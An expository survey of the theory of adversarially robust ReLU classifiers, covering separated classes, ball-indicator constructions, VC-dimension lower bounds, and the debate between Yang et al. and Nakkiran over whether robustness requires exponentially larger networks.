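# How large a ReLU network must be to classify robustly: when a robust decision rule exists but is hard to approximate

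## Background: ReLU networks, adversarial perturbations and separated classes

A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right label after someone slightly alters its input. Neural networks often lack this robustness. An image classifier that labels almost every test photograph correctly may fail on the same photographs after an adversary changes the pixel values by amounts a person would not notice. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and researchers disagree about why they are so hard to get rid of.

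One proposed answer concerns the size of the network. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that if the classes are far enough apart, some rule labels every point correctly, even under small perturbations. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, then proved that in the worst case a network needs exponentially many parameters in the number of input coordinates to do the same. The two theorems are compatible because the first is about functions in general and the second is about the functions that a network of limited size can compute. Researchers still disagree about what the theorems together imply for the networks people train, and following the dispute requires a few exact definitions.

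### Networks and their size

The building block is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a further number (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ to the result, so that it computes x ↦ σ(w·x + b). In a ReLU network σ is the rectified linear unit, σ(t) = max(0, t), which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer. The layer as a whole applies an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a shift, and then applies σ to every coordinate. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a deep network as a chain of such layers with one last affine map at the end. With three layers it reads

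f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

For two classes, labelled −1 and +1, the predicted label is the sign of f(x). Affine maps and σ are both continuous and piecewise linear, so f is too. The input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and f is affine on each. A ReLU network can therefore approximate a curved boundary between classes only by using many flat pieces, and its size limits how many it can form.

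The depth L is the number of layers (three in the formula above), the width is the largest number of units in a hidden layer, and the size is the number of parameters (weights and biases). Li and colleagues count only the nonzero parameters, while Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count every entry of every matrix, including zeros, because practitioners report network size that way. For a sparsely connected network, the two counts can differ by a factor as large as the input dimension. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, counts the input as a layer and so reports a depth one greater than under the convention used here.

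### What the adversary may do

An adversary of radius δ may replace an input x with any x′ within distance δ of it. The distance depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so an ℓ∞ adversary of radius 0.1 may change every coordinate by 0.1 at once. For a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 coordinates, such a change has ℓ2 length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

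A linear score w·x shows the difference between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 adversaries. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that an ℓ∞ adversary of radius δ can move the score by δ times the sum of the absolute weights, since it can push every coordinate in the harmful direction. If w has 784 weights of 1/28 each, its ℓ2 length is 1. An ℓ∞ adversary of radius 0.1 can then move the score by 2.8, because many changes that are each too small to see add up, while an ℓ2 adversary of the same radius can move it by only 0.1.

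With a distribution over pairs (x, y) of inputs and labels, and a training set of N such pairs, the three kinds of error are:

- clean error: the probability that sgn f(x) ≠ y;
- robust error: the probability that sgn f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ;
- robust training error: the fraction of training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) for which sgn f(x′) ≠ yᵢ for at least one x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ δ.

The robust error is never below the clean error, because the adversary may leave the input alone. It can be much higher, since one bad point anywhere in the ball around x is enough, and that point need not resemble anything in the data. (Li and colleagues use the name "robust test error"; Yang and colleagues work with one minus the robust error and call it astuteness.)

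Two classes are separated if every point of one is at least 2ε from every point of the other. The most important quantity below is the robustness ratio ρ = δ/ε, the adversary's radius δ divided by half the distance between the classes.

Two points on a line illustrate the role of ρ. One point is at −1 with label −1 and the other is at +1 with label +1, each with probability one half. The distance between them is 2, so ε = 1. A rule that switches labels at 0.95 has zero clean error, but an adversary with δ = 0.1 can move the right-hand point to 0.9, where the rule gives the wrong label, so the robust error is one half. A rule that switches at 0 has zero robust error for every δ below 1. If δ = 1.2, the left-hand point can reach 0.2 and the right-hand point can reach −0.2, so a rule with zero robust error would have to assign both labels to every location between −0.2 and 0.2, which no function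 can do.

At δ = ε exactly, the two balls touch at 0, and whether a robust classifier exists depends on the exact definitions. If the balls include their edges, 0 would again need both labels. Kim and colleagues leave the edges out, but they require the network's output to equal the label, not just to have the right sign. Continuity would then force the output at 0 to be both −1 and +1, so no continuous function works. Robustness is possible in general only for ρ below 1.

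For a finite training set, only the ratio matters. Kim and colleagues point out that multiplying every data point by a constant c and dividing the first weight matrix by c leaves the network's outputs and number of parameters unchanged. This rescaling is not available when the classes may be any sets inside a fixed cube such as [0, 1]ᵈ, as in the theorems of Li and colleagues on robust error. The side of the cube then sets the unit of length, and ε matters on its own because a smaller ε allows the label to change in more places within the cube.

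The papers' notation differs from ours. Yang and colleagues write r for our ε, and ε for the adversary's radius. Kim and colleagues write μ for δ. Li and colleagues mostly write the radius as cε, so their c is our ρ. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, write λ for the whole distance 2ε, and μ for δ.

### A ball made of ReLUs

Several of the constructions in this field rest on one small part, the ball indicator: a subnetwork that outputs 1 within distance δ of a chosen centre c, outputs 0 beyond a slightly larger distance R, and takes values in between on the shell. In the ℓ∞ norm one can build it by hand from two identities,

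|t| = σ(t) + σ(−t) and max(a, b) = a + σ(b − a).

With the first, two ReLUs per coordinate give the distances |xᵢ − cᵢ|. (Li and colleagues print the identity with a factor ½ in front, which would halve every distance; it holds without the factor.) With the second, the network compares the distances in pairs, keeps the larger of each pair, and repeats until only the largest is left. That number is r = ‖x − c‖∞. Two more ReLUs cut it off:

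output = σ((R − r)/(R − δ)) − σ((δ − r)/(R − δ)).

For r up to δ, both terms are active and their difference is 1. Between δ and R, only the first term is active, and it falls steadily from 1 to 0. Beyond R, both terms are zero.

Take d = 2, centre c = (0.4, 0.7), δ = 0.1 and R = 0.2:

| Input | Distances in the two coordinates | r | First cut-off unit | Second cut-off unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
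| (0.46, 0.62) | 0.06 and 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0.55, 0.66) | 0.15 and 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.35, 0.95) | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 0.06 + σ(0.08 − 0.06) = 0.08 in the first row and 0.15 + σ(0.04 − 0.15) = 0.15 in the second.

This network has hidden layers of 4, 2 and 2 units and 22 nonzero parameters. The number of nonzero parameters grows linearly with the dimension, as O(d). When d is a power of two, it is 10d + 2, which gives 10,242 for d = 1,024. If we also count the zeros, as Kim and colleagues do, the first layer alone has more than two million parameters at that dimension, because each of its 2,048 units has a weight for every input, though only one of those weights is nonzero.

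R can be as large as 2ε − δ. If the centre is a training point, any point z of the other class is at least 2ε away, so every perturbed version of z is at least 2ε − δ away, where the indicator is 0. This choice of R is larger than δ exactly when δ < ε, which is again the condition ρ < 1. The output then falls from 1 to 0 in the shell between radii δ and R. As ρ approaches 1, the shell gets thinner and the weights 1/(R − δ) grow without bound, while the number of parameters stays the same.

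Yu and colleagues avoid the maximum. For each coordinate they measure the excess, which is how far |xᵢ − cᵢ| goes beyond δ, then add up the excesses, divide by 2ε − 2δ and subtract the result from 1. Inside the ball every excess is zero, so the value is 1. At a perturbed point of the other class at least one excess is 2ε − 2δ or more, so the value is at most 0. This needs only one hidden layer, but the shell has a different shape. With the numbers above, which correspond to ε = 0.15, the point (0.55, 0.85) has two excesses of 0.05 and gets the value 0, whereas the first construction gives 0.5.

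In the ℓ2 norm the ball is round, and a function with flat pieces cannot reproduce a round set exactly. The network has to approximate the squared distance, the sum of (xᵢ − cᵢ)², and cut off between δ² and R². Everything then depends on how cheaply ReLUs can square a number, and Yarotsky showed that they do it very cheaply. Let g be the hat function on [0, 1] that rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, which takes three ReLUs. Feeding g into itself gives a sawtooth, with twice as many teeth at each repetition. The sum

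x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − …

approaches x². At x = 0.25 the first correction gives 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, and the second brings this to 0.0625, which is the exact square. With m corrections the sum is exact at all multiples of 1/2ᵐ and never off by more than 1/4ᵐ⁺¹ elsewhere. Each correction costs a fixed number of units and divides the worst error by four, so an error of η costs O(log(1/η)) parameters. The explicit version in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) has width at most 5 and depth at most ½ log₂(1/η), rounded up, plus one. For an error of one in a million that is 11 layers. Li and colleagues add up d such squares and arrive at O(d log(d/η)) parameters for the squared distance. A round ball costs more than a cube, then, but only by a logarithm.

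### Counting labelings

Constructions of this kind show that a certain number of parameters suffices. Proving that fewer are not enough requires ruling out every network of the smaller size, usually by counting the labelings such networks can produce.

A family of classifiers can be, for example, all networks with a given architecture and any weights. Each classifier in the family assigns a pattern of N labels to a set of N points. The growth function Π(N) is the largest number of different patterns that the family can produce on any set of N points. This number is at most 2ᴺ, and the family shatters a set of N points if it produces all 2ᴺ patterns on that set. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

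An interval classifier on the line labels points +1 inside [a, b] and −1 outside. Such classifiers can give two points all four label patterns, but they cannot give three points the pattern +1, −1, +1, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of this family is therefore 2. On N points, an interval contains either no points or a run of neighbouring points, so the family produces N(N + 1)/2 + 1 patterns. For ten points, that is 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Zhao sets out, any family of VC dimension k produces at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, k) patterns on N points, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of N. For fixed k, this bound grows polynomially in N, whereas the number of possible patterns grows exponentially. Intervals reach this bound exactly. For ten points, it is 1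 + 10 + 45 = 56.

Intervals have two parameters and VC dimension 2, and half-spaces in d dimensions have d + 1 parameters and VC dimension d + 1. The two numbers can differ, however. Zhao's counterexample is the rule sgn(sin(ax)), which has one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points. Relating parameter count to VC dimension for ReLU networks therefore requires a separate theorem.

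Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) show in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU architecture with W parameters and L layers has VC dimension O(WL log W). For almost all combinations of W and L, some architecture reaches the order of WL log(W/L), so the upper bound can't be improved much. To prove the lower bound, they encode the desired labels in the binary digits of the weights and read the digits back with interval indicators. Each indicator uses 5 units and 11 parameters, and is the one-dimensional case of the ball indicator.

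Li and colleagues mistakenly give the upper bound on the VC dimension as O(W log(WL)), without the factor L in front of the logarithm. Bartlett and colleagues include that factor, as does a later proof in Li and colleagues' paper. The error does not affect the paper's exponential lower bounds, which need only that the VC dimension is at most polynomial in W.

If a task requires an architecture to produce every labeling of some N points by changing only its weights, then the VC dimension of that architecture is at least N. The VC dimension is also at most a constant times WL log W, so WL log W must be at least of order N. The number of parameters W therefore cannot be small unless the depth L is large enough to compensate.

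Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the VC dimension is at most of order W times the number of units. A network has no more units than parameters, so its VC dimension is at most of order W². Being able to realize every labeling of N points therefore takes at least order √N parameters, however deep the network is. For a million points that is about a thousand parameters, up to a constant, which is easily manageable. For 2ᵈ points it is order 2 to the power d/2, and with d = 784 no computer could store such a network. Exponential lower bounds are proved by finding a robust classification task in which exponentially many points can be labeled freely.

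### Four questions

Discussions of robust networks easily run together four things that have separate answers.

For separated classes and ρ < 1, assigning each input to the nearer class gives a robust rule. Whether a robust rule exists is a question about the data alone, with no limit on how complicated the rule may be.

Whether a network of a given size can represent a robust rule depends on its architecture, not on training. A lower bound on size holds for every choice of weights, including those no training algorithm would find. The required size also depends on whether the network must be robust on N training points or on the whole distribution, and the sizes in these two cases differ greatly.

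Yang and colleagues exhibit networks that are both accurate and robust on some image datasets, and say the remaining problem is how to train them with existing methods. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some network of depth 2 and width 2 gives the right label to every training point and to everything within δ of it, so we shouldn't expect any algorithm to do this quickly on all datasets. But that result is for a very small, fixed architecture. When Yu and colleagues can choose the architecture, they construct a suitable network in polynomial time, with O(Nd) nonzero parameters. A tight limit on size can therefore make a network hard to find even when one exists.

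Can anyone verify that a given network is robust? A failed attack proves little, since a stronger attack may succeed. What one wants is a certificate, in Zhao's definition a proof that the label stays the same throughout the ball around a given input. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* puts the difficulty plainly:

 computing a network's robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, and even approximations are hard to obtain. The work in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) therefore mostly keeps to classifiers with Lipschitz constant 1, whose output never changes by more than the input does. For these a lower bound on the robust accuracy is easy to compute, although the true value may be higher.

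A positive answer to one of these questions does not settle the next. A robust network of modest size may exist even if gradient descent never finds it, and a network may be robust even if nobody can prove it. But if every network below a certain size has high robust error, then no training method can make a network below that size robust, and no certificate can prove that it is.

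## First view: separated classes always allow a robust rule

Training a network to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary test images. Yang and colleagues argued that when the classes are far enough apart, this loss comes from how people train networks, whereas several other researchers had concluded by 2020 that some loss was unavoidable. Besides proving their existence theorem, Yang and colleagues measured four standard image datasets and found the classes further apart than the theorem requires.

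### The distance classifier

Let A be the set of all points with label +1 and B the set of all points with label −1, at least 2ε apart. Write dist(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest point of A. The distance classifier takes the sign of

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (2ε),

so it gives each input the label of the nearer class.

To prove that this rule is robust, suppose x moves by a distance t. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any set changes by at most t. The difference of two distances then changes by at most 2t, and f by at most t/ε, so f has Lipschitz constant at most 1/ε. A point of A has distance 0 to A and at least 2ε to B, so f ≥ 1 on A, and similarly f ≤ −1 on B. An adversary of radius δ can change f by at most δ/ε = ρ, so f is at least 1 − ρ at any perturbed point of A. This bound is positive whenever ρ < 1.

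Nothing here depends on the norm, the dimension or the shape of the classes. The argument also covers more than two classes, if the rule picks the nearest one: after the attack the true class is at most δ away and every other class at least 2ε − δ. (Yang and colleagues state the theorem for the borderline case δ = ε, where two classes can tie.)

Take a line on which class A fills the intervals [0, 0.2] and [0.8, 1], and class B is the single point 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so ε = 0.15. Then f equals 1 at 0.2, falls to 0 at 0.35 and reaches −1 at 0.5. An adversary with δ = 0.1, so ρ = 2/3, can push the point 0.2 to 0.3. There f = (0.2 − 0.1)/0.3 = 1/3, which is exactly 1 − ρ. A small ReLU network computes this f without error, since on [0, 1]

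f(x) = 5/3 − (10/3)x − (10/3)σ(x − 0.2) + (40/3)σ(x − 0.5) − (10/3)σ(x − 0.8).

### How far apart the images are

For each training and test image, Yang and colleagues searched for the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest of these distances for training and test images. The last two columns follow from the distances for training images, with ε set to half of each.

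| Dataset | Attack radius δ | Training to training | Test to training | Training distance ÷ δ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 | 0.06 |

The theorem requires a ratio above 2, and all four datasets meet this condition. Yang and colleagues summarize the separation as 3 to 7 times the attack radius, which fits the first three datasets but not Restricted ImageNet, where the separation is 36 times the radius.

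These figures exclude a few problematic images. One SVHN image appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, and another is so noisy that it lies very close to an image of a different digit. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 examples. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two very noisy images. If the duplicates are kept, the smallest distance is zero and no classifier can be right on both copies, but this causes only a handful of errors, so the cleaning seems harmless.

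### Networks that had seen the test images

Even if a robust function exists, the networks people use might be unable to approximate it. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures with access to the test data, which they call an unfair advantage. They used a convolutional network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers for MNIST, and a 40-layer residual network for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They trained the networks by robust self-training, which here minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the loss under attack.

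The MNIST network reached 99.99% clean accuracy and 99.98% accuracy under attack. The figures were 100% and 99.90% for SVHN, and 100% and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. So a network of ordinary size is large enough to classify nearly all these images accurately and robustly, at least against the attacks tested, which do not certify robustness. But the networks were given the labels for these images, so their scores are not evidence about unseen images. The networks are examples of robust memorization, which Yu and colleagues showed needs only O(Nd) nonzero parameters.

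### The case against current training methods

The same kind of network does far worse without access to the test set. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% test accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst perturbation it can find for each image, gave 83.51% on clean images and 43.51% under attack. The adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate under attack on the training images, so it failed mostly in generalizing to new images.

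Yang and colleagues also estimated how smooth each network was around the test images. For each image, they searched the ball of radius δ for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios. This local Lipschitz estimate was 426 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 26 after adversarial training. It was 13 for the strongest setting of TRADES, a method that penalizes changes in the output within the ball. TRADES also had the best accuracy under attack, 48.58%.

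More smoothness did not always help, though. On MNIST, raising the TRADES penalty from its lowest to its highest setting made a small network smoother but cut its clean accuracy from 99.26% to 97.54% and also lowered its accuracy under attack. Neither accuracy fell in a larger network, so the small network's limited capacity may have contributed to the drop.

If generalization is the problem, standard remedies for it should help. The researchers tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES at its middle setting from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank from 33 points to 8. On CIFAR-10, dropout also improved TRADES, but adversarial training and robust self-training lost a little accuracy under attack and became less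 smooth, contrary to the paper's remark that dropout lowers the local Lipschitz constant for all methods. Every figure comes from a single run.

Yang and colleagues therefore concluded that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is "not inherent" but a consequence of current training methods. The experiments show a large generalization gap that a better method can narrow, but they do not show that any method can close it.

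### When the classes overlap

The best-known argument for an unavoidable tradeoff is an example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is y times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

Each weak feature predicts the label poorly alone, but their average predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary of radius 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label, which changes the average's mean to −0.03y and makes its sign almost always wrong. A rule that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without this attack.

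No classifier can be both highly accurate on clean data and robust to this attack. After the attack, an example with label +1 and first feature +1 has exactly the distribution of an unattacked example with label −1 whose first feature is wrongly +1. A classifier with very low clean error must output −1 on most examples of the latter kind, so it must also output −1 on most of the attacked ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the clean error is e, the accuracy under attack is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times e. With 99% clean accuracy, it is at most 19%. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof covers every classifier.

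The example does not contradict the existence theorem, because its classes are not separated. Gaussian noise can put a point of either class anywhere, so ε is zero. Even if we measured separation between the centres of the noise, which are 2η apart in each coordinate, ρ would be 2. Yang and colleagues make this argument and add that real attack radii are small compared with the distances in their table.

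Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, give an exact formula for the smallest possible robust error that also covers cases between full separation and heavy overlap. For two equally likely classes, they match the probability of one class with that of the other so that as much as possible falls into pairs at most 2δ apart. The adversary can move both members of such a pair to the same place, so any classifier gets one of them wrong. If the best matching puts a share m of the probability into such pairs, the smallest possible robust error is m/2. For separated classes and ρ < 1 there are no such pairs, so the minimum is zero. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between the error of robustly trained networks and this minimum widened as the radius grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. This fits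 the view that training achieves less robustness than the data allow.

Morris and colleagues show that a robust rule can be close to the most accurate one even where classes overlap. They consider the classifier with the lowest robust error among all classifiers. Under regularity conditions on the class densities, its boundary lies within order √δ of the most accurate classifier's boundary, and within order δ if that boundary is smooth. To get the same guarantee from a finite training set, they need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension d, up to order 1/δ³ᵈ.

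### From a sample to a distribution

The theorem is about the full sets A and B, while the measurements are about samples from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that if close images of different classes exist, they are rare enough not to turn up in the test sets. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove a version of the theorem that allows a small amount of overlap. Suppose each class has all but a share α of its probability in some set, and at most a share β within 2δ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error at most α + β.

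The example of Tsipras and colleagues suggests that the smallest distance in a sample reveals very little about overlap, because random points in high dimensions are far apart whatever their labels. In a sample of 50,000 points from their distribution with d = 10,000, two points with different labels differ by independent noise in each of 10,000 coordinates, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of those differences. The chance that any such pair lies within 4 of each other is below one in a hundred billion. The attack radius is 0.06, so this sample would pass the separation test with a ratio above 66, higher than that of any of the image datasets, even though no classifier for the distribution is both accurate and robust.

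Yang and colleagues' own control experiment points the same way. They gave the images random labels and measured again. The smallest distance between training images of different classes fell to 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, which is still more than 2δ in both cases. A perfectly robust rule therefore exists for these randomly labelled training sets as well, and it would be worthless on new images. (SVHN and Restricted ImageNet failed the test with random labels, at 0.012 and 0.)

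Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tested the nearest-neighbour rule, which is a distance classifier built from the training images alone. In the ℓ∞ norm, its clean test accuracy was 78.92% on MNIST, 18.23% on CIFAR-10 and 21.15% on Restricted ImageNet. The rule can fail on separated classes because a test image may be far from every training image of another class and still further from those of its own. Park and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is intrinsic to the input space, since separation is not enough without tight clustering within each class. That conclusion is too strong, because tight clustering is a sufficient condition for the nearest-neighbour rule to succeed, and other rules can succeed without it. These datasets also could not meet the condition in the ℓ∞ norm, because each has classes with two images at distance 1, the largest distance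 possible, and the condition would require different classes to be further apart than that. The low scores do show that f depends on the whole of A and B, which nobody has.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, extend the distance classifier to overlapping classes by giving each point outside the data the most likely label at the nearest point inside. They prove that a vote among the k nearest training points, which requires storing the entire training set, approaches this rule as the set grows, provided k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of points but more slowly than the number itself.

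### The cost of computing the distance

The existence theorem also does not determine how large the network must be. For a finite set of N points in d dimensions under the ℓ∞ norm, a ReLU network with O(Nd) nonzero parameters can compute f exactly by computing the distance to every point and taking the smallest for each class. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million. When A and B are whole regions, the network has to follow the entire boundary between them. On the interval [0, 1], the label can change at most 1/(2ε) times, since each change requires a gap of 2ε, and a few ReLUs per change are enough. In a d-dimensional cube, the number of separate places where the label can change may grow exponentially with d, and Li and colleagues proved that in the worst case the network must grow exponentially too.

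## Second view: a robust rule can be far more complex than an accurate one

Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for the gap between the robust rules that exist and the networks people obtain. A year earlier, in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) had proposed a different cause, that the classifiers researchers search among may all be too simple to be robust. On some tasks, a simple rule is accurate and even withstands random noise, but resisting an adversary takes a far more complex rule.

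### Three explanations

People seem to classify images robustly, so Nakkiran assumes that robust rules exist for images and distinguishes three reasons why training might still fail to find one. A robust rule may take more data to learn than an accurate one, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. It may take more computation to find, as Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argued in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. Or it may have to be more complex than an accurate rule, for example a larger network.

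Unlike data and computation, which are obstacles to learning, complexity is a property of the task itself. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Nakkiran mentions the possibility both that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is too weak and that the networks it finds are too simple.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) had already pointed out that a robust rule might exist, and even be known, yet take too long to compute. In its example, one class consists of random strings of n bits. The other consists of the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches n/2 random bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. The outputs are so sparse among all strings that a robust rule exists, but no efficient rule does much better than guessing, even without an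 adversary. Images are different, because they are easy to classify accurately. Nakkiran wanted tasks on which only robust classification is hard.

### Many weak clues

In Nakkiran's first construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to δ = 1/2.

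The sign of the sum of the coordinates is an accurate rule. Each product y·xᵢ has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the sum leans towards the label by 0.02n on average, while its random fluctuations grow only like √n. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded variables, limits the clean error to exp(−0.0002n). For n = 100,000 that is about two in a billion. (Nakkiran gives the mean as 0.01, which affects the constants but not the conclusions.)

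Random noise of the same size as the attack does little harm, because independent changes mostly cancel. For n = 100,000, their sum has a standard deviation of about 91, compared with a lean of 2,000 toward the label. The adversary pushes every coordinate away from the label, which shifts the sum by 50,000.

Other weights do not rescue the linear rule. With weights w, the adversary can lower y(w·x) by half the sum of the absolute weights, whereas the mean of y(w·x) is at most 0.02 times that sum. To survive the attack, y(w·x) would have to exceed its mean by at least 0.48 times the sum of the absolute weights. By Hoeffding's inequality this happens with probability at most exp(−0.48²/2), or about 0.89. Every linear rule therefore has a robust error of at least 0.11, and accurate ones do much worse. A rule that adds up k coordinates survives only if more than three quarters of them agree with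 the label:

| Coordinates added up | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.867 |
| 101 | 0.42 | above 0.9999 |
| 10,001 | 0.023 | almost exactly 1 |

Nakkiran proves a general version for rules of this kind. The probability of surviving the attack is at most exp(−0.48²k/2), while the clean error is at least 0.49ᵏ, the probability that all k coordinates are wrong. Together these give

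robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1,

with γ about 0.16 at this radius. A clean error of one in a billion then forces a robust error of at least 0.96.

Rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding fixes this. Suppose the label is +1 and the coordinates are (1, 1, −1, 1, −1), which sum to 1. The adversary changes them to (0.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5), which sum to −1.5. Rounding restores the original values, so the sum is 1 again. This rule's robust error equals its clean error, which is exponentially small.

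Exact rounding jumps at 0, which a ReLU network cannot do because its output is continuous. But no attacked coordinate ever lands strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, so the network may do anything there. The function

h(t) = σ(2t + 1) − σ(2t − 1) − 1

equals −1 up to t = −1/2, rises as 2t, and equals 1 from t = 1/2 onwards. Applying it to every coordinate takes 2n ReLUs, and the whole network has about 6n nonzero parameters, against n for the linear rule. In this example, then, robustness multiplies the size by about six.

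These classes are not separated, because any string of signs can occur with either label. But for odd n, the strings whose majority disagrees with their label are exponentially rare. If we remove them, any two points from different classes differ by 2 in some coordinate, which gives ε = 1 and ρ = 1/2.

The example of Tsipras and colleagues also involves adding up many weak clues, but there every classifier faces a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In Nakkiran's example, linear rules face this tradeoff, but a rule that can round avoids it. Nakkiran suggests that the tradeoff seen in practice may likewise come from the structure of current classifiers.

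Schmidt and colleagues had studied the same remedy for a more general version of this distribution, and they also tried it on images. They replaced the first layer of a network with two fixed ReLUs per pixel that together approximate rounding. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to binary, they saw no significant difference.

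### A giveaway that the adversary can erase

Since rounding is so cheap, one might hope that a robust rule is always an accurate rule plus a little preprocessing. Nakkiran's second construction rules this out. Let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. Draw a string z at random and set

x = (δg(z), z), y = g(z).

(Nakkiran writes ε for the adversary's radius, and the labels here are 0 and 1.) The first coordinate is 0 or δ depending on the label, so a classifier that compares it with δ/2 has zero clean error. But an adversary of radius δ can set this coordinate to 0 on every input. To answer correctly after that, a classifier has to compute g(z) from z.

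For a small case, take n = 2 and δ = 0.1, and let g be 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1:

| z | Label | Input | Input after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 01 | 1 | (0.1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 10 | 1 | (0.1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 11 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

A linear rule classifies every input correctly before the attack, but no linear rule gets all four inputs right after it, because the two inputs labelled 1 have the same midpoint as the two labelled 0. Two ReLUs are enough, because σ(z₁ + z₂) − 2σ(z₁ + z₂ − 1) equals 1 for the strings 01 and 10, and 0 for the other two. A similar piecewise linear function with more pieces computes whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, using O(n) parameters. An exponential gap therefore requires a g that is itself hard to compute.

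A robust rule exists whatever g is, as long as δ < 1/2. Two strings with different labels differ in at least one bit, so the classes are at least 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm and ε is at least 1/2. The rule rounds the bits of z and looks up g(z) in a table. (Nakkiran's introduction allows any radius below 1, but from δ = 1/2 onwards the adversary can set all coordinates to 1/2 and leave nothing to classify. The formal theorem assumes δ < 1/8.)

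Li and colleagues list Nakkiran's result among those that don't account for separation. Nakkiran doesn't discuss it, but the classes in this example are separated. They are also linearly separable, like the data in the later theorem of Li and colleagues.

### Why a random function needs an exponentially large network

Nakkiran takes g to be a random function and relies on the known fact that such functions are hard to compute. The proof is a count. There are 2ⁿ strings, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible functions g. By a bound of Bartlett and colleagues, a ReLU architecture with W parameters and L layers can label m points in at most (4emL)^(LW) ways, where e = 2.718… With m = 2ⁿ, an architecture that can compute every g must satisfy

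LW · (n + log₂(4eL)) ≥ 2ⁿ.

For n = 100 and ten layers, that means more than 10²⁷ parameters.

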